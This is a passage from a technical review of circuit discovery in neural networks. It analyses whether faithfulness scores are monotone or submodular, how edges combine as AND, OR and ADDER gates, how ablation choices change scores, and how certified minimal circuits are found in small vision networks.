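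The team's first remedy was the filter that drops unstable edges. On the validation sets, it raised CPR in all six settings, for example from 2.93 to 3.19 for GPT-2 on IOI, but it worsened CMD in four of them. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285, which means the circuits were more than ten times as far from the model's behavior by this measure.

Their second remedy, the positive–negative ratio, addresses CMD. They suspected that ranking by absolute score selects too many negative edges. With a ratio of 0.6, the method fills 60% of the edge budget with the edges that have the highest positive scores and the other 40% with those that have the largest remaining scores of either sign. The table shows CMD on the validation sets, where lower is better.

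| Model and task | Absolute ranking | With the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.0411 | 0.0221 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.0254 | 0.0217 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.0564 | 0.0606 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 0.1403 | 0.1484 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 0.1234 | 0.1058 |
| Gemma-2, ARC-Easy | 0.0417 | 0.0548 |

The ratio nearly halved CMD for GPT-2 but helped in only three of the six settings. This result is weak because the team chose the best ratio for each setting, between 0.3 and 0.9, on these same validation sets. Combining the ratio with the filter worked much better for Gemma-2 on multiple-choice questions, where CMD fell to 0.0586. No single balance of positive and negative edges suits every model and task, as one would expect if the amount of counteracting machinery varies between them.

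### Scoring closeness to the model

One reply to all this is that f measures the wrong thing. If the aim is to reproduce the model, a circuit that scores 1.3 is as far off as one that scores 0.7, and a better score would treat them alike:

g(C) = 1 − |1 − f(C)|

Wu and Barez use this score, with negative values set to 0, and call it normalized deviation faithfulness. Since g cannot exceed 1, the full model always has the best possible score, and the proof from f(C) > 1 no longer applies.

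But g can still fall as the circuit grows toward the full model. If an edge takes f from 0.9 to 1.3, then g falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Wu and Barez give examples of real circuits that overshoot by more than this, each on a single multiple-choice question. One with f = 1.32 has g = 0.68, and one with f = 2.15 has g = 0. The first circuit contains about two-thirds of the model's edges. The full model does worse on the original question than on the corrupted one, and the circuit's f exceeds 1 because it does even worse than the full model on the original question.

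The problem is clearest when two edges cancel. Suppose edge p adds 5 to the logit difference, edge q subtracts 5, and the remaining edges, R, add 2. The fully ablated model has a logit difference of 0, and the only possible next words are "Mary" and "John". The last column below gives the KL divergence from the full model's output, which is 0 when the outputs match.

| Circuit | Logit difference | f | g | KL divergence |
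|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R and p | 7 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 0.47 |
| R and q | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 2.33 |
| R, p and q (full model) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The circuit R already matches the model perfectly. Adding only p or only q makes it worse than the empty circuit on both g and the KL divergence, and adding the other edge restores the match. Neither measure therefore improves monotonically as edges are added, even though the full model is optimal on both.

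The distance score also makes submodularity harder to satisfy. Effects in this network are additive, so the interaction of p and q in f is zero. In g, given R, the interaction is 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = +5, because each edge is harmful alone but offsets the other when both are included. Therefore g is neither monotone nor submodular, even though f is additive.

The published CPR figures also show that g is not monotone. Any circuit with f above 2 has a negative g, which is lower than the empty circuit's 0. The averages in the earlier table imply that such circuits exist in five of the six settings, all except Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. Raising negative values to 0, as Wu and Barez do, makes little difference. As edges are added to build such a circuit, f goes from 0 to above 2. Unless a single edge causes the whole jump, some intermediate circuit has an f between 0 and 2, where the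 distance score is positive, and adding the remaining edges brings the score back to 0.

A milder change is to cap f at 1, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues do in their summary score. Capping hides any drop that ends at 1 or above, but not drops that end below 1. For example, the simpler IOI circuit scores either 97% or, after capping, 100% of the model's logit difference, while the larger 26-head circuit scores 87%. The distance score also falls, because the gap to the model grows from 0.1 to 0.46.

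### How the ablation and the averaging affect the score

Whether a circuit scores above 1 can depend on the details of the test. Wang and colleagues described their IOI circuit as a set of edges at particular word positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads, which gave a score of 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that ablating the excluded edges instead, at the same word positions, gives a median score well over 100%. These percentages subtract no baseline, but they pass 100% at the same point where f passes 1. The edge-level test therefore gives evidence against monotonicity on most prompts, while the original 87% score gives none. But the drop from the simpler circuit to the 26-head one occurred under the original method, so that method also produced evidence against monotonicity.

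Other choices shift the score as well:

- Replacing each head's average output with its output on one corrupted sentence lowered the score, as did ablating at every word position.
- The score rose with the number of sentences used to compute the average.
- Sentences that name the giver first scored higher than those that name the recipient first.

The order of averaging also affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio of the circuit's average to the model's. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher scores. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. The ratio of the averages is 3.5 / 4.1, or 85%, while the average of the ratios, 75% and 500%, is 288%. On real IOI prompts, a few per-prompt ratios reach tens of thousands of percent.

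The ablation also determines what the empty circuit does, and so where the scale of f begins. In one task, the language model Pythia-2.8B has to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. With every edge ablated to its average value, the model is right about a third of the time, which is chance. It is never right when every edge is set to its value for an athlete from a different sport, because the edges then carry evidence for a wrong answer.

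The choice of ablation can change the marginal gain of an edge, as in one tiny transformer. Researchers compiled it from a known program that computes the proportion of x's so far in a string of letters. The program uses only each letter's position from the edge between the input and the attention head. Positions are the same in every string, so taking the edge's value from another string changes nothing, and adding the edge back to the circuit gains nothing. Setting the edge to zero destroys the position information, so under this ablation the circuit needs the edge to work.

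## The view that edges interact in both directions

A network's faithfulness can fail to be submodular even if none of its edges are harmful. Some edges duplicate one another, which gives diminishing returns, while others work only in combination, which gives increasing returns. If a network contains both, its faithfulness is neither submodular nor supermodular.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify edges that lead into the same node by how they combine. In an AND gate, the node affects the output only if the circuit includes all of the edges. In an OR gate, any one of them is enough. In an ADDER gate, each edge contributes its own amount regardless of the others.

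They built each gate in a toy transformer with one layer and two attention heads. Each head outputs a constant, and the next node adds the two outputs to get x and applies a function to x. Both constants are 1, except in the ADDER gate, where the second is 1.5. ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The table shows the result under zero ablation and the interaction between the two edges.

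| Gate | Function | Neither edge | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

All three gates are monotone. Suppose a network adds the outputs of an AND gate and an OR gate, each worth half of the performance. The interaction is +0.5 for the AND pair and −0.5 for the OR pair. The positive value rules out submodularity and the negative value rules out supermodularity, but f is still monotone.

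Gates with more than two edges are harder to detect. In a three-edge AND gate, any two edges have an interaction of +1 if the third is present and 0 if it is absent. In a three-edge OR gate, the interaction is −1 if the third is absent and 0 if it is present. Testing pairs only in the full model would therefore miss the OR gate, and testing them only in the empty circuit would miss the AND gate.

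### A path does nothing until it is complete

Edges in series provide a more general argument against submodularity, because every deep network has them. Suppose edge a runs from the input to a node u, and edge b runs from u to the output. Under corrupted-input ablation, including only b adds nothing, because u still computes its corrupted output. Including only a also adds nothing, because b still carries that corrupted output. So f(a) and f(b) both equal f(∅).

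If the path helps, f(a, b) is greater than f(∅), and therefore

f(a) + f(b) < f(a, b) + f(∅)

Submodularity requires the left side to be at least as large as the right. The two edges behave like an AND gate regardless of what u computes.

The argument extends to the whole network. Only an edge that runs directly from the input to the output can change anything when it joins the empty circuit, so greedy selection would have almost nothing to guide its first choice. Under submodularity, no edge can add more to a larger circuit than it adds to the empty one, so the full model could not score higher than the direct edge alone. On IOI, the direct edge adds nothing, because at the position where the model predicts the next word, it carries only the word "to", which is the same in the clean and corrupted sentences. The full model would therefore have to score 0, but f(N) is 1 by definition. IOI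 faithfulness under this ablation is therefore not submodular in any transformer, and the same holds for any task whose corrupted inputs keep the last word and the length of the clean ones.

The argument requires all the substitute values to come from a single run on one corrupted input, since otherwise u might not reproduce the value that b carries when ablated. The path must also raise f. If it lowers f, the interaction is negative, but then f is not monotone.

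Third, edges in the circuit must carry freshly computed values, as they do in the formula of Hanna and colleagues. If they carried values stored from the clean run, b could deliver the clean signal without a, and the interaction would be zero. But then the score would depend only on the edges into the output.

Under zero ablation, if only b is in the circuit, u receives zeros, but its biases may still produce a nonzero output for b to pass on. So f(b) can differ from f(∅), while f(a) still equals f(∅) because nothing passes on u's new output without b. The interaction is then f(a, b) − f(b), which is positive whenever u is more useful with its real input than with zeros. The same reasoning applies to mean ablation.

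With any fixed substitute values, adding an edge to the empty circuit leaves faithfulness unchanged unless the edge ends at the output. If faithfulness were submodular, edges that do not end at the output could therefore never improve it in a larger circuit either. The model would then have to do at least as well as it normally does when every head and MLP received only substitute values, which contain no information about which name appears twice in an IOI sentence.

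Choosing whole nodes as the units avoids the problem for paths through a single node, because including u brings in both a and b. But the name movers in IOI depend on earlier heads, and including only the name movers or only the earlier heads leaves the path between them broken, so the argument then applies to pairs of nodes instead of pairs of edges.

Another option is to choose whole paths. In *IPE: Isolating Path Effects*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) ablate one path from input to output at a time, and point out that ablating a single edge affects every path that contains it. Their method recovered the known IOI circuit. The series argument doesn't apply to whole paths, because a complete path can work alone. However, GPT-2 small has about 2.7 × 10²² paths, and those that meet at the same node can still form AND and OR gates.

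### Backup heads as OR gates

The backup name movers in IOI are the best-known example of redundancy in a language model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports a similar result in factual recall, where disabling one attention layer increases the effect of another. This is surprising because nothing disables parts of a model in normal use.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how complete this compensation is in the language model Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of its training data. It compared each head's direct effect on the output with the change in output when the head was ablated. For many heads in later layers, the change was smaller than the direct effect but still noticeable, so other components had made up only part of the loss. OR gates in real models are therefore only approximate. If either of two heads alone gives a score of 0.8 and both together give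 1, their interaction is −0.6 instead of the −1 of an exact OR gate.

Ablating edges may not trigger this compensation, because a later head changes its behaviour only if its input changes. If a researcher cuts the edge from a name mover to the output but leaves the name mover's edges to later heads intact, those heads receive the same input as before and do not compensate. Ablating whole heads can therefore make individual edges seem more redundant than they are.

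Redundancy also means that several circuits can be equally faithful. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that when the inputs vary, a discovery algorithm in effect samples from a set of circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable.

### Attention as a source of both gates

An attention head decides how much to attend to a position by taking the dot product of two vectors, a query and a key. If ablation changes the query from q to q′ and the key from k to k′, the interaction of the two in this attention score is

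q·k − q·k′ − q′·k + q′·k′ = (q − q′)·(k − k′)

Under zero ablation, q′ and k′ are both zero, so the score is q·k if the circuit includes both edges and 0 otherwise. When q·k is positive, the edges act as an AND gate. With other substitute values, the interaction can be positive or negative.

A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. *AtP* (2024) notes that if only one key varies, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. This curve can turn additive effects into either kind of gate. Suppose two edges feed the same query, and each raises the score for one position by 8.

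| Score with neither, one and both edges | Attention weight | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| −12, −4, 4 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 | +0.95 |
| −4, 4, 12 | 0.02, 0.98, 1.00 | −0.95 |

The edges form an AND gate if the score starts far below the steep part of the curve and an OR gate if it starts just below that part. This fits Tan and colleagues' general formula, in which the leading interaction between two edges depends on the curvature of everything downstream. The architecture does not fix the sign of that curvature.

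The flat ends also make gradients unreliable for queries and keys. *AtP* therefore recomputes the attention weights after each change to a query or key. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. It gives better scores for individual queries and keys but does not measure their interactions.

### Interactions measured directly

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, tested all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads in GPT-2 small under mean ablation. For each pair of heads, they looked for the largest positive interaction (synergy) and the largest negative one (redundancy) across all combinations of the other eight heads. The table gives some of their results, measured in logit difference. S-inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name.

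| Heads | Pairs | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Induction and duplicate-token | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |

The induction head finds what followed an earlier occurrence of a word. It relies on the previous-token head, which records what came before each word, and the two interact positively. The duplicate-token head detects repeated words in another way and interacts negatively with the induction head. Performance on these prompts is therefore neither submodular nor supermodular in the heads. Across all 26 heads in the circuit, 204 pairs had more synergy than redundancy and 121 had the reverse.

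The signs of the reported values are more trustworthy than their sizes. The paper's text gives +0.193 as the strongest net synergy of any pair among the ten heads, which is incompatible with the average of 0.383 for four of them. The text also describes heads with the same role as mostly redundant, but the paper's figures show more synergy than redundancy in both groups of such heads.

A negative interaction does not always mean redundancy, either. In the 26-head analysis, negative name movers and S-inhibition heads have an average net interaction of −0.877, even though they do not duplicate each other. A more likely explanation is that negative name movers suppress the name movers' prediction, so they do more harm once the S-inhibition heads have made that prediction accurate.

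Studies that remove components can use "redundancy" in the opposite sense. In an OR gate, removing both edges does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found this pattern for the name movers and their backups. In an AND gate, removing both does less damage than that sum, because removing the first edge already breaks the gate.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that ablating two features of a biological model together had about 74% of the effect expected from ablating them separately. For three features from the same pathway, the figure was 59%. The paper calls this redundancy and finds no synergy. If faithfulness falls in proportion to the measured effect, the features interact positively in f, as in an AND gate or a series path.

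*ApproxBrain* (2026) interprets a similar result more cautiously. In a simulated network based on a map of neural wiring, removing either of two neurons destroyed performance on a walking task, and removing the other as well did almost no further damage. The interaction was −0.89 when measured as damage, or +0.89 when measured as performance. The paper describes this as consistent with a serial pathway but not proof of one.

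### What noising and denoising can find

Noising corrupts an edge in an otherwise clean run, and denoising restores it in an otherwise corrupted run. For two edges into the same node, noising measures one edge's contribution when the other is clean, and denoising measures it when the other is corrupted. The interaction between the edges is the difference between these two measurements.

An edge in a two-edge AND gate scores 1 under noising and 0 under denoising, while an edge in an OR gate scores 0 under noising and 1 under denoising. An edge in an ADDER gate scores the same under both tests. Chen and colleagues conclude that noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates, while denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates.

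Under noising, how many edges of an OR gate a method finds depends on how it searches. ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and deletes those that seem unimportant, keeps one edge of a two-edge OR gate. It deletes the first edge because the second still works, and the second then becomes essential. Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep, also finds one. EAP finds neither because it scores each edge with the other intact. Under denoising, the methods miss edges of AND gates in the same way.

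Most discovery methods use noising, so the OR edges they keep are partly arbitrary. Chen and colleagues tested this by generating 30 circuits with different random seeds for each method, both with noising alone and with both interventions combined. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, pairs of circuits found with noising alone differed by more edges than those found with both interventions. The average gap was about 90 edges for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP.

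The team also used the two tests to classify edges. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two edges into the same node in GPT-2 small on IOI. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, though this partly follows from the definition, since noising had not found those edges.

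In the IOI circuit, AND gates mostly combine edges from heads with different functions. The induction head, for example, needs both the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. OR gates mostly combine edges from heads with the same function, such as several S-inhibition heads feeding a backup name mover. The results of Aghilar and colleagues do not clearly support the induction-head example, since they found a synergy of only 0.024 between the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. However, they ablated whole heads and included only one of each type, so their result is not directly comparable to the edge-level one.

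The share of each gate type depends heavily on the method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR edges, and Edge Pruning also found few AND edges. ADDER gates contributed most to the output with every method, while AND and OR gates contributed about equally.

These results do not establish how common the gates are in the network itself. The team matched the sizes of the noising and denoising circuits because a larger noising circuit would cause some ADDER edges to be mislabelled as AND. But two circuits of the same size must each have the same number of edges that the other lacks, so the equal numbers of AND and OR edges are partly a product of the method.

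The ADDER label is also weak evidence of additivity. Two edges in series would both receive it, because corrupting either one breaks the path in the clean run and restoring either one repairs it in the corrupted run, yet their interaction in f is positive. An XOR gate, which is active only when exactly one of its two inputs is, would also pass both tests, although its interaction is −2. In the final version of their paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify XOR gates. The large contribution of ADDER gates is therefore compatible with strong interactions.

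### Completeness and the combined score

A faithful circuit can leave out important parts of the mechanism if it contains only one edge of an OR gate. Completeness requires a circuit to include all of them. Wang and colleagues tested it by disabling further heads in both the circuit and the model. Chen and colleagues use a simpler test, in which they remove the whole circuit from the model and measure how much performance falls. In terms of f, this drop is 1 − f(N∖C), where N∖C contains every edge outside the circuit.

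The smallest fully faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate, whereas the smallest fully complete circuit contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. In the earlier example with one AND gate and one OR gate, a circuit with both AND edges and one OR edge has a faithfulness of 1 but a completeness of 0.5. A circuit with one AND edge and both OR edges has a faithfulness of 0.5 and a completeness of 1.

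It is therefore natural to optimise faithfulness and completeness together. Chen and colleagues did this by combining noising and denoising, which produced more complete circuits than noising alone. The circuits found with EAP were also more faithful, while those found with ACDC and Edge Pruning were about as faithful as before.

A similar combination is common in image attribution, which ranks the regions of an image by their importance to a model's prediction. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, study the score

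F(X) = G(X) + G(U) − G(U∖X)

where U is the set of all regions and G(X) is the model's response when it sees only the regions in X. The first term measures whether X is sufficient for the response, and the other two measure whether it is necessary. Earlier work had justified greedy search on this score by analogy with submodular functions. Gu and colleagues prove that F is submodular only if it is modular.

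The proof compares each set with its complement. For two regions i and j and a set S that contains neither, let S* be all the regions outside S other than i and j. If I_F and I_G denote the interaction of i and j in F and G, then

I_F(S) = I_G(S) − I_G(S*)

Swapping S and S* reverses the sign, so I_F(S*) = −I_F(S). If F is submodular, neither value can be positive, so both must be zero. This applies to every pair and every S, which makes F modular. The same argument shows that F is supermodular only if it is modular.

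Gu and colleagues also argue that G itself is not generally submodular, because some regions provide overlapping evidence and others are informative only together. On one image, a greedy search's response curve levelled off for the vision model Grounding DINO but steepened for another, Florence-2.

The theorem applies directly to circuits if the combined score is faithfulness plus the drop in performance on removal:

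h(C) = f(C) + 1 − f(N∖C)

Since f(N) = 1, this is the same formula with f in place of G. The function h is monotone whenever f is, because each edge's gain in h is the sum of two gains in f. But h is submodular only if every pair of edges has the same interaction at S and at S*.

In a network with only two edges, S and S* are both empty, so the condition always holds and even AND and OR gates are additive under h. Three-edge AND and OR gates are not additive. For a three-edge AND gate, h is 0 for the empty circuit, 1 for any circuit of one or two edges, and 2 for all three. A three-edge OR gate has the same values. For both gates, the interaction of two edges is −1 without the third edge and +1 with it. Adding completeness to the score therefore makes the two gates indistinguishable but does not give them diminishing returns.

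Changing the weights does not solve the problem. Suppose completeness has a positive weight w:

h(C) = f(C) + w(1 − f(N∖C))

If w is less than 1, applying the submodularity condition at both S and S* shows that f itself must be submodular, which series paths rule out. If w is greater than 1, f must be supermodular, which OR gates rule out.

The theorem does not cover every measure of completeness. Wang and colleagues' test compares the circuit with the model under many separate ablations, so it does not fit this formula. Chen and colleagues' combined objective does not fit either, because it adds a distance from the clean output to a distance from the corrupted output, and the proof requires the same function in both terms.

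## The view that faithfulness should be monotone by definition

The counterexamples to monotonicity so far concern scores that researchers chose for other reasons. Hadad and colleagues instead choose a yes/no test of faithfulness that they can prove is monotone. A simple search is then guaranteed to return a circuit with no superfluous parts. Their circuits consist of neurons or convolutional filters (small pattern detectors in image models), but the definitions also apply to edges.

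### Robustness to inputs and patches

Researchers usually test a circuit on a finite sample of inputs, with one fixed rule for choosing the substitute values. A circuit that passes may still fail on a slightly different input or with slightly different substitutes. Hadad and colleagues therefore test circuits over whole regions of inputs and substitute values.

Let y(z) be the full model's output on input z. Let y_C(z, α) be circuit C's output on z when the components outside C are set to the values α, called a patch. Let δ be the largest acceptable error.

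- C is input-robust if |y_C(z, α) − y(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in a region Z, with α fixed. Z might contain every image whose pixels each differ by at most ε from those of a sample image.
- C is patching-robust if |y_C(x, α) − y(x)| ≤ δ for every sample input x and every patch α that can arise when the full model runs on an input in a region Z′.

The test that they prove monotone varies the input and the patch together:

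|y_C(z, α(z′)) − y(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z and every z′ in Z′

Here α(z′) is the set of values the excluded components take when the full model runs on z′. This is stricter than applying the two tests separately, because a circuit might pass when either the input or the patch changes but fail when both do.

### Why a larger circuit still passes

The proof requires that the patching region Z′ contain the input region Z and that the model's reachable activations be closed under concatenation. Closure means that if some components can take certain values on one input in Z′, and other components can take certain values on another, then a single input in Z′ produces all those values together.

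Suppose C passes the test and C′ is C plus one component c. Fix an input z in Z and any allowed patch α′ for the components outside C′.

1. When C′ runs, c computes some value v. The components before c hold a mixture of values, some computed from z and some set by the patch.
2. By closure, applied layer by layer, some input in Z′ produces exactly this mixture in the full model. On that input c has the value v, so v is reachable.
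3. By closure again, α′ and v can occur together, so together they form an allowed patch for C.
4. Running C on z with this patch puts the same value in every component as running C′ with α′. The outputs are therefore equal, and since C passes with every allowed patch, the error is at most δ.

C′ therefore passes too. Intuitively, a larger circuit leaves fewer components to patch, and the test already allowed for any value that a newly included component computes.

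The second step of the published proof is slightly too simple. It assigns each circuit component its value from the full model's run on z, but patched components earlier in the network can change that value. Closure also covers this case, so the result still holds.

With a single fixed patch, the argument fails at the third step. The test of C covered only one value of c, such as zero or its mean, and v is usually a different value. So C passing the test implies nothing about C′.

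A small network from the same paper shows the difference. For an input x between 0 and 1, its three hidden components v1, v2 and v3 all equal x, and so does its output, v1 − v2 + v3. The table gives each circuit's largest error over this range for four ways of setting the excluded components. In the third column, the excluded components all take their values from a single other input between 0 and 1. In the fourth, each can take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others.

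| Circuit | Zero | Mean (0.5) | Values from one input | Independent values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| v1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| v2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| v3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| v1, v2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| v1, v3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| v2, v3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| v1, v2, v3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.4, the tests in the first three columns accept {v3}, reject {v1, v3} and accept the full model, so none of them is monotone. The third column is the combined test of Hadad and colleagues, with Z and Z′ both equal to the range from 0 to 1. This test is not monotone because the three components always have equal values, which violates closure. When the values vary independently, the largest error never rises as the circuit grows.

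### Closure in deep networks

Exact closure is almost impossible in a network with more than one layer. It requires that, for any inputs z and z′, a single input produce both the values of all first-layer neurons on z and the value of any one later neuron on z′. But the first-layer values determine the later neuron's value, so that neuron must have the same value on z and z′. Closure therefore holds only if every later neuron is constant across the patching region.

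All four networks in the paper's experiments have components in at least two layers, and Hadad and colleagues do not report checking closure. Their theorem therefore does not show that the test is monotone for these networks, although it might be.

Changing the test repairs the proof. The new test gives each component a range wide enough to contain anything it could compute while its inputs vary independently within their own ranges, and lets the excluded components take any combination of values from their ranges. Whatever c computes now lies in its range, so the second and third steps hold without closure. This test is stricter because it includes combinations that the model never produces. In the table, {v3} has no error when the patch comes from a real input but an error of up to 1 when the values are independent. Such ranges also tend to widen from layer to layer, so in a deep network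 only very large circuits might pass.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Monotonicity matters to Hadad and colleagues mainly because of what it implies about minimal circuits. They distinguish four kinds:

- A quasi-minimal circuit is faithful and contains at least one component whose removal breaks faithfulness.
- A locally minimal circuit is faithful, and removing any one component breaks it.
- A subset-minimal circuit is faithful, and removing any non-empty set of components breaks it.
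- A cardinally minimal circuit is faithful, and no faithful circuit has fewer components.

Their example is a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. Node v1 equals x₂, nodes v2 and v3 both equal x₁, nodes v4 and v5 both equal x₁ XOR x₂, and node v6 is always 0. XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six nodes. The two copies of x₁ cancel, and so do the two copies of x₁ XOR x₂, so the output equals x₂. A circuit's output is the XOR of only the nodes it includes, and the circuit is faithful if that output equals x₂ on all four possible inputs.

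The circuit {v1} is faithful. Adding v2 changes the output to x₂ XOR x₁, so {v1, v2} is not faithful. Adding v3 cancels the effect of v2, so {v1, v2, v3} is faithful again. The test is therefore not monotone.

Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 are faithful, and each stronger kind of minimality leaves fewer of them.

| Kind | Number of circuits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | all six nodes |
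| Locally minimal | 8 | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 | v1 |

The full set of six nodes is quasi-minimal because removing v1 breaks it, but it is not locally minimal because removing v6 changes nothing. Hadad and colleagues use the first five nodes as their quasi-minimal example, but that circuit is also locally minimal. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is locally minimal but not subset-minimal, because removing v2 or v3 alone breaks it but removing both does not.

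Under a monotone test, a locally minimal circuit is always subset-minimal. If removing one component makes a circuit fail, removing others as well must also make it fail. Otherwise, adding those others back would turn a passing circuit into a failing one, which monotonicity rules out.

### One-pass elimination

The basic search in the paper starts from the full model and tries deleting each component once, leaving it out if the remaining circuit is still faithful. ACDC follows a similar loop. Repeating the pass until no more components can be deleted takes up to about n² faithfulness tests for n components and guarantees a locally minimal circuit, whether or not the test is monotone. Binary search needs far fewer tests but guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit.

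If the faithfulness test is monotone, a single pass of deletions is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the pass returned C, but a smaller circuit D inside C was also faithful. Then some component c is in C but not in D. The search kept c because the circuit at that point was unfaithful without it. But that unfaithful circuit contained all of D, because the search never deleted anything in C. A monotone test cannot accept D and reject a circuit that contains it, so C must be subset-minimal.

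In the XOR network, elimination removes only v6, whatever order it uses. After that, deleting any single node breaks the circuit, so even repeated passes leave five nodes, although v1 alone is enough.

Even under a monotone test, elimination may miss the smallest circuit. Suppose a circuit is faithful if it contains edge a or if it contains both edges b and c. If elimination tests a first, it removes a because b and c are enough for faithfulness, and then it must keep both. The result {b, c} is subset-minimal but twice as large as {a}.

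### Blocking sets and the smallest circuit

Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal leaves every possible circuit unfaithful, to find the smallest circuit. Under a monotone test, one check is enough to show that a set is blocking, because if the full model fails without the set, every smaller circuit that lacks it also fails.

A circuit is faithful exactly when it contains at least one component from every blocking set. If it contains none of the components in some blocking set, it is unfaithful by definition. Conversely, if a circuit is unfaithful, the components outside it form a blocking set. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest set that contains at least one component from every blocking set, known as the minimum hitting set.

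In the example with a, b and c, the smallest blocking sets are {a, b} and {a, c}. The minimum hitting set is {a}, which is the circuit that elimination missed.

Listing every blocking set is rarely feasible, but a partial list still gives a lower bound on the size of a faithful circuit. Every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each blocking set on the list, so none can be smaller than the list's minimum hitting set. If that hitting set also passes the faithfulness test, it is a smallest faithful circuit. The search checks all sets of one component, then of two, and so on, and computes the minimum hitting set after each round. Minimum hitting set is NP-complete, but modern solvers often handle it well.

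Without monotonicity, the bound can be wrong. In the XOR network, removing any one of the first five nodes breaks the full model. The search would therefore treat each of these nodes as a blocking set and put all five into its hitting set. That circuit passes, so the search would return five nodes as the minimum, when the true minimum is one.

### Certified circuits in small vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images for guiding a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). They used a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. They joined the full model and the circuit into a single larger network so that the verifier could bound the difference between their outputs.

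For the input test, each circuit had to match the model near three images, which came from the same class in the three classification datasets. The researchers set excluded components to zero and ran one-pass elimination twice, once checking only the sampled images and once requiring a proof for the whole region. In the table, "robust" means the verifier could prove that the circuit stays within the tolerance throughout the region. All the certified circuits are robust because each deletion required a proof.

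| Dataset | Components in network | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Sampled: time | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

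The certified circuits are only slightly larger, and on MNIST they mostly extend the sampled ones. On average, a certified MNIST circuit adds 4.1 neurons to its sampled counterpart and omits 0.8 of the counterpart's neurons. The low robustness of sampled circuits depends partly on the criterion. On MNIST, the tolerance was 2 units of the correct class's logit. When circuits instead had to preserve half the model's margin between its top two classes, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust. The sampled circuits then averaged 5.2 neurons, and the certified ones averaged 12.0.

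In a second experiment, the researchers held the input fixed and varied the patch. On MNIST, certified circuits averaged 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zero patching and 19.2 for mean patching. Only 58% of the zero-patching circuits and 56% of the mean-patching circuits were robust. But on CIFAR-10, certified circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they are little help in identifying which filters matter.

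These two experiments are better evidence for certification than for monotonicity. The first uses a fixed zero patch and the second a fixed input, so neither uses the combined test. One-pass elimination has therefore not been proven to return a subset-minimal circuit in either experiment.

Only the third experiment used the combined test, on 50 MNIST images. The search for blocking sets covered sets of up to three neurons, of which a 34-neuron network has 6,579, and each image required thousands of verifier queries. No circuit was smaller than the lower bound. Some circuits from one-pass elimination matched it, and some hitting sets passed the test themselves.

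This agreement is only weak evidence that the test was monotone, although a circuit smaller than the bound would have refuted monotonicity. In the XOR network, for example, elimination and the hitting set agree on an incorrect answer of five nodes.

### The cost of verification

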